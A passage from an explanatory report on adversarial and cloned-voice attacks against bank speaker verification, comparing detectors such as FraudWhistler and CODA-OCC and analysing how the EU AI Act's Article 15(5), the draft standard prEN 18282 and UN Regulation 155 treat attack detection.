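AdvSV 2.0, a dataset by Wang, Lei and colleagues, contains about 630,000 adversarial audio clips totaling 800 hours. It covers attacks delivered as audio files and attacks played over the air. For the over-the-air attacks, the team played the clips on three loudspeakers, priced from $50 to $300, and recorded them with three phones, so each basic attack has nine recordings in addition to the file version.

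The table gives the share of attacks that the speaker model accepted as the target person. The attacks in the last column were designed to account for the distortion that playback causes.

| Attacker had access to | Model attacked | File | Through the air | Through the air, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| The attacked model | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
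| Three other models | RawNet | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Three other models | ECAPA | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

Keeping the speaker model secret evidently gives a bank little protection. When attack audio was played over the air against RawNet, attackers with access to only three other models did better than attackers with access to RawNet itself. Wang, Lei and colleagues attribute the fragility of attacks built on RawNet to the model's learning directly from the raw sound wave, while the other three models start from features modelled on human hearing.

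The recordings took place in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. An ordinary room would probably have reduced the success rates of over-the-air attacks, but not those of attacks on files.

### Detectors that compare scores

Many earlier detectors apply the idea behind feature squeezing to the similarity score. They clean the audio and flag the input if this sharply lowers the score.

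Comparing speaker scores before and after cleaning the audio works best if the detector uses the model that the attacker targeted. In an invented example, noise designed to fool a bank's model raises the attacker's score on that model from 0.10 to 0.60, and cleaning lowers it to 0.15. On a different model, the same audio scores 0.14 before cleaning and 0.11 after, which is almost no change. A security company without access to the bank's model could therefore miss a successful attack. A detector that uses the bank's own model can also miss noise that barely changes the score, but this usually does little harm because such noise rarely gets the attacker accepted.

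*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, is an add-on for existing systems that applies the same principle with several alterations at once. It makes eight altered copies of a recording, for instance by adding noise or echo or removing fragments, and the speaker model scores each copy. A small classifier, trained only on genuine recordings, then checks whether the scores vary more than usual.

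In the verification test, FraudWhistler flagged 87.8% of 500 attacks, and WaveGuard, which normally compares transcripts, flagged 80.6%. Adding FraudWhistler lowered the system's acceptance rate for genuine recordings from 99.7% to 94.3%, or about one more rejection in every 19 recordings. Wang, Xu and colleagues give a higher headline figure of 98.7%, which also counts attacks that the detector missed but the speaker model rejected.

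They also played the attacks in a furnished room. With 60 decibels of background noise, at least 95% of the attacks failed even without a detector, which supports the suspicion that AdvSV's quiet studio made the attacks easier.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 15 alterations before building their detector, FraudWhistler, and kept six, partly because some of the others backfired against informed attackers. For example, sounds designed to survive smoothing gave steadier scores after smoothing than genuine speech. The finished detector's worst-case accuracy against an informed attacker was 84%.

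FraudWhistler has two practical limits as an add-on. The reported extra time of 3.4 milliseconds covers making the copies and classifying the scores, but not running the speaker model on all eight copies. At 179 milliseconds each, that would take about 1.4 seconds if the model processed them one after another. FraudWhistler also needs the model's similarity scores. A version that received only "accept" or "reject" let through 31% of genuine speakers.

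### CODA-OCC

CODA-OCC, the detector that Wang, Lei and colleagues published with AdvSV 2.0, doesn't use the speaker model's scores. It learns what genuine speech looks like and flags everything that differs too much. A network called wav2vec 2.0, which others had already trained on large amounts of speech, supplies the features. Training then looks for a centre c and a radius R that make

R² + average of max(0, ‖z − c‖² − R²)

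as small as possible, where z is the position of a genuine recording in the feature space. The first term favours a small sphere, and the second penalises genuine recordings that lie outside it. In use, the detector flags a sound if its distance from c exceeds R.

With two features, c at (0, 0) and R at 1, a clear genuine recording at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.78 from c and passes. An attack at (1.2, 0.9) is 1.50 from c and triggers an alarm. But a genuine call from a busy street might lie at (0.9, 0.8), which is 1.20 from c, and the detector would flag that too.

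CODA-OCC adds two refinements to reduce such mistakes. It learns a separate sphere for each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and keeps the spheres' centres apart, because early layers capture acoustic properties while later ones capture speech sounds and word meanings. It also trains on two collections of genuine speech, Libri-Light (audiobooks) and VoxCeleb2 (YouTube videos with background noise), and pulls the two collections' centres and feature distributions together.

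The table shows what each step contributed. The first row is a 2022 detector that compares scores before and after cleaning.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Audiobook speech wrongly flagged | YouTube speech wrongly flagged | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score comparison | 70.0% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| One sphere, audiobooks only | 61.9% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 37.4% |
| Sphere for each layer, audiobooks only | 81.8% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
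| Full CODA-OCC | 88.8% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

The simple version treated two thirds of genuine YouTube speech as an attack, only because it differed from audiobooks. The full version still flagged a fifth of that speech, although it had been trained on other speakers from the same collection. Calls to a bank would be a third kind of recording, and the error rate on them can't be predicted from these results.

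CODA-OCC could achieve a high detection rate by detecting playback instead of adversarial noise, because at least nine in ten attacks in the test set had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, and the genuine speech had not. Detecting playback would still be useful to a bank, but it would miss attacks submitted as files, and the published rates don't separate these from played attacks. The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the detector. The comparison omits FraudWhistler, so the results don't show whether a bank should prefer it to CODA-OCC.

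If one call in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 294 of CODA-OCC's alarms would be real at the audiobook error rate, and about one in 2,242 at the YouTube rate. A call centre that received 10,000 calls a day, one of them an attack, would wrongly flag 260 callers a day at the audiobook rate or 1,990 at the YouTube rate.

### Cloned speech and ordinary distortion

Detectors of cloned speech face similar problems. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) applied 17 ordinary changes, such as compression and background music, to genuine and computer-generated speech. They tested six open detectors and several commercial ones from unnamed vendors. The table gives the share of genuine recordings from one dataset that three commercial systems correctly accepted. Each figure is based on about 100 recordings.

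| Change to genuine speech | System I | System II | System III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Echo | 53% | 93% | 22% |
| Shifted pitch | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Changed speed | 14% | 25% | 3% |

The last two rows matter less for a bank, because a phone line doesn't normally change a caller's pitch or speed. Echo and compression are more worrying, because someone who calls from a tiled bathroom or over a poor connection could trigger an alarm with System III. System II handled both changes well on this dataset.

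The changes also made the systems miss more cloned speech. On the same dataset, the most harmful change cut the three systems' detection rates from 96–99% to 57–69%. On a second dataset with newer speech generators and more languages, the rates under that change were 13%, 81% and 48%, so a buyer can't assume that products in this market perform alike.

Müller and colleagues then retrained an open detector on all 17 changes. Its average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.9%, compared with 99.4% on unaltered sound. Retraining on only nine of the changes worked almost as well (94.6%), so some of the protection carried over to changes the detector was not trained on. Accuracy recovered less fully on speech with a changed speed, rising from 51.5% to 84.5%. These gains apply to distortions the developer has anticipated, or similar ones.

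### ASVspoof

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges, gives researchers a common test for such detectors. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes the fourth edition, which had separate tasks for replayed recordings and computer-generated speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) added adversarial attacks in *ASVspoof 5* and collected speech from far more people in varied surroundings. One track tests detectors alone, and another tests them together with speaker verification, which is closer to what a bank needs.

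The test set contains 680,774 recordings from 737 speakers who don't appear in the training data, according to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026). The test set uses 16 attack methods, compared with eight in training. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists the attacks as computer-generated speech, converted voices and adversarial attacks, and adds that the organisers compressed recordings in various ways to imitate transmission. The list doesn't include replayed recordings, so a good result is weak evidence that a system would stop a fraudster who plays back a recording of the customer.

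Wang, Delgado and colleagues report that the attacks badly weakened the organisers' reference systems and that the competitors' entries did much better. But one competing team warned in *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) that detectors tend to overfit their training data and perform poorly in new conditions. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that the test's crowdsourced data can carry wrong labels, and that the organisers don't fully disclose some attack methods, which makes results harder to reproduce.

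### Voice identification at banks

In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a cloned voice. Biometric Update reports that he made the clone by uploading five minutes of his speech to a free voice-generation service, and that he could see his balance and recent transactions once he was in. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, quoted the security expert Rachel Tobac advising organisations to replace voice checks with multi-factor authentication. One success doesn't show how often such attacks work, but it did show that an outsider needed no special equipment.

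Criticism has since grown sharper. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing". Shearman (2026), in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, describes voice checks as still widely deployed in finance and public services. Scamicide complains in its blog entry *Scam of the day* (2026) that many banks still call these checks safe.

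These are outside opinions, not decisions by banks or regulators, and they don't show how many institutions have kept, supplemented or dropped voice identification. The advice is mostly to supplement it. Central Banking, a trade publication, recommends additional authentication methods and staff training.

### After an alarm

A bank can ask a flagged caller to confirm the call in its app, ring back on the number it has on file, or transfer the caller to a human agent. Each response delays genuine callers who are flagged. The table uses CODA-OCC's rates and one attack in 10,000 calls, and assumes that the response always stops the fraud. The costs per caller are invented. The next two columns show how large a fraud must be for the response to save more than it costs.

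| Response | Cost per caller | Audiobook error rate | YouTube error rate | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in the app | €0.20 | €59 | €450 | The caller has lost the phone |
| Call back | €2 | €590 | €4,500 | The fraudster has changed the number on file |
| Human agent | €4 | €1,170 | €9,000 | The agent believes the voice |

Confirmation in the app takes little enough effort to be justified even with many false alarms. But some callers may be calling because they have just lost their phone, and people without a smartphone need another way to confirm their identity. A call back helps them if they have a landline, though they have to hang up and wait.

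A human agent can ask follow-up questions and notice an odd request, but shouldn't judge by ear whether the voice is real. BID Daily Newsletter's *Voice Clones and Bank Fraud* (2026) describes a Los Angeles man who handed over $25,000 after a caller who sounded like his son said he was in trouble after a car accident. If a parent can mistake a clone for their own child, an agent who has never met the customer has little chance of spotting one. The agent also shouldn't fall back on a date of birth or Social Security number, because a fraudster may already have both. Setting off the alarm would then lead to an easier check than the one it replaced.

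As with voice assistants, the bank can also require a second factor for every payment and change of phone number. The voice check would then only speed up routine enquiries, although Cox's experiment shows that even those can reveal a customer's balance and transactions.

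## European rules that ask for detection

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require some recognition systems to have measures against attacks, including ways to detect them. The Act describes ethical principles for AI in general, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that it makes some of them legally binding for high-risk systems. A bank, however, decides for itself whether to check a caller's voice for manipulation.

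Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as remote biometric identification, and Annex I lists the product laws, such as the one on medical devices. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### Article 15(5)

*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". For weaknesses specific to AI, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". The listed attacks include adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

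"Where appropriate" can mean either that a provider needs all five kinds of measure whenever an attack is a realistic threat, or that it may leave out detection if prevention is good enough. The article sets no true or false positive rate and doesn't specify how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. The provider first decides what is appropriate, and an authority may later disagree. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists the strength of these protections among the points that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes-or-no answer. It also recommends an effective alert system and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

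The description of adversarial examples fits some manipulated inputs better than others. If an attacker adds a tumour to a CT scan and the screening model reports it, the model has read the image correctly. The general duty to withstand attempts to alter a system's outputs probably covers this attack, but the sentence on detection may not. A clinic that alters its own scans to defraud an insurer may also fall outside the article, because the clinic is arguably not an unauthorised third party.

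Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, perform consistently and cope with errors and faults, which limits how many false alarms a provider can accept. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine inputs may help a provider meet the duty on attacks but make these other duties harder to meet.

### Logs, people and incident reports

No article of the Act specifically covers attack alarms, but several general duties apply to them. Recital 66 names record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity (reprinted beside Article 15 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

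Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify a risk. An alarm about a manipulated input would normally qualify. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In six months, the camera with 5,400 false alarms an hour would log about 24 million of them, so an investigator would need a way to find the few alarms that matter.

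Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it safely. The provider must also help them avoid relying too readily on the output. If one alarm in 626 is real, an alert labelled only "possible attack" does little to help them decide whether to disregard the output.

Under the Act, a serious incident is an event that leads to harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. An alarm alone does not qualify, so an attack that the detector stops usually goes unreported. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. If an attack succeeds and injures someone, the provider must report it even if everyone takes it for an ordinary error, and the logs may later show the cause.

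### The new dates

These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu showed the same dates in August 2026.

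The duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define these systems but not the chapter containing the duty, so the duty will have little effect until those rules apply.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A face-identification product launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without an attack detector. Adding one later might count as a significant change, which would make the product subject to all the other requirements too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

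### The draft standard prEN 18282

A technical standard could make "where appropriate" more precise. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15(5) and repeats the article's list of measures and attacks. According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal.

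The free sample stops partway through the definitions, and the criteria are in the paid text. The table of contents lists separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for adversarial attacks. The chapter on testing has headings for attacker knowledge, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria start on the same page as four other headings, so they are very unlikely to contain separate error rates for X-rays, faces and street scenes.

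According to the draft's introduction, if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", providers can use another measure and justify it in their documentation. The draft also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits faint noise but not a large printed patch. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A tester who relied on the first definition could fail to test for patches.

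The public enquiry began in May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comments from 15 May to 15 July. A catalogue entry from June lists the CEN-CENELEC draft as unpublished, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. Publication on that date would leave providers almost eleven months before the first deadline, but the draft reached the enquiry more than eight months late.

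Even if the standard is published, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation matters even more for remote biometric identification, because a provider that applies such standards in full may assess its own system instead of going to an independent body.

### Where the duty applies

| System | Does Article 15(5) apply? | Date or other route |
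|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical AI in devices that need outside assessment | Yes, but the Commission may limit it | 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Not directly | Vehicle approval rules, including UN Regulation 155 |
| Aircraft | Not directly | Aviation rules that must take the requirements into account |
| One-to-one face or voice verification | Not for that use alone | General security and data protection law |

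Remote biometric identification compares a person, typically at a distance, with a database of many people. Where the law allows it, Annex III classifies it as high-risk. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This helps against an attacker who makes the system mistake one person for another, but not against a pattern that hides its wearer, because people check only the matches the system reports. The minimum logging rules have the same weakness, since they require the system to keep input images only for searches that led to a match.

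Face verification only checks whether an applicant is the person they claim to be. Annex III explicitly excludes systems whose sole purpose is this kind of check, including speaker verification at a bank. The duty to detect attacks therefore doesn't apply in the field where attack detectors are already sold commercially. A bank can still require an injection test under CEN/TS 18099, but Article 15 doesn't oblige it to.

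Medical software that looks for cancer in scans usually needs an outside assessment under EU device law, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. However, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because device law already gives equal protection. Article 15, which explicitly mentions adversarial examples, is one of the articles it can limit. The overall level of protection must not fall, but a general IT security duty could replace that explicit mention.

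A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, and meets that law's conditions. This applies to many biometric products but not to medical devices or cars, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A provider that rents its recognition model from a cloud service therefore has a legal argument for requesting the model's activations if its detector needs them. This may give it access that Falcon's designers did not have.

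### Road vehicles and UN Regulation 155

Road vehicles come under Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply to products in that section. The EU is to add corresponding requirements to the vehicle rules "in due course". The Omnibus sets no date for this, although it requires the new requirements for machinery, which it moved to the same section, to apply by 2 August 2028. It also lets member states allow road tests that check whether a vehicle's AI would meet Articles 8 to 15, even though these articles don't bind the manufacturer directly.

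UN Regulation 155 already requires carmakers to detect cyberattacks. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system, and each vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks and to provide data for investigating them. The manufacturer must also report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year.

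It is doubtful whether this covers a manipulated road sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Feeding false images into the camera's data connection clearly poses such a threat, but putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't touch the car, and the camera records the sign as it looks. The annex of threats deals mainly with servers, communication links, software updates and the vehicle's own data. A carmaker that protects all of these well could plausibly win approval without a detector for adversarial patches.

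### Should the law require detection?

The best argument for a duty to detect attacks is that the operator often doesn't pay for the ones it misses. In the earlier example, refusing flagged inputs was worthwhile only if a missed attack cost more than 625 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs the operator €1 and a missed attack does €2,000 of damage, refusal is worthwhile overall. But if €1,800 of that damage falls on a patient or a passer-by, the operator loses only €200 and will let the flagged inputs through.

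A duty could also produce evidence that nobody has now. Logs from many deployers would help estimate the base rate of attacks, although someone would have to investigate enough alarms to tell attacks from mistakes.

However, a duty to detect manipulated inputs may reward detectors that pass a fixed test but fail when the attacker adapts. MGM, the medical defence that failed when Levy and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of its design, would have passed a test with standard attacks. A certificate based on such a test would do more harm than good if it led a hospital to spend less on securing its network. Attackers could also read the published standard, buy a certified product and practise on it.

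This objection applies less to a duty that leaves the method open than to a rule that sets a fixed list of attacks and a pass mark, against which it is strong. A test could give evaluators full knowledge of the detector and time to design new attacks, limit false alarms, and require a repeat when better attacks appear. The headings of prEN 18282 on attacker knowledge and on when to repeat tests suggest that its drafters have considered this. Even such a test can mislead if the evaluators' attack is poor, as the tests of neural audio codecs showed.

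Because Article 15(5) is worded flexibly, a provider whose software accepts only scans with a valid signature from the scanner could argue that the signature check is its detection measure. Unlike a statistical detector, that check also works against attackers who know about it. If the law instead required a detector for adversarial examples, the provider might have to add one that raises a thousand false alarms a year and misses the attacks that matter most.
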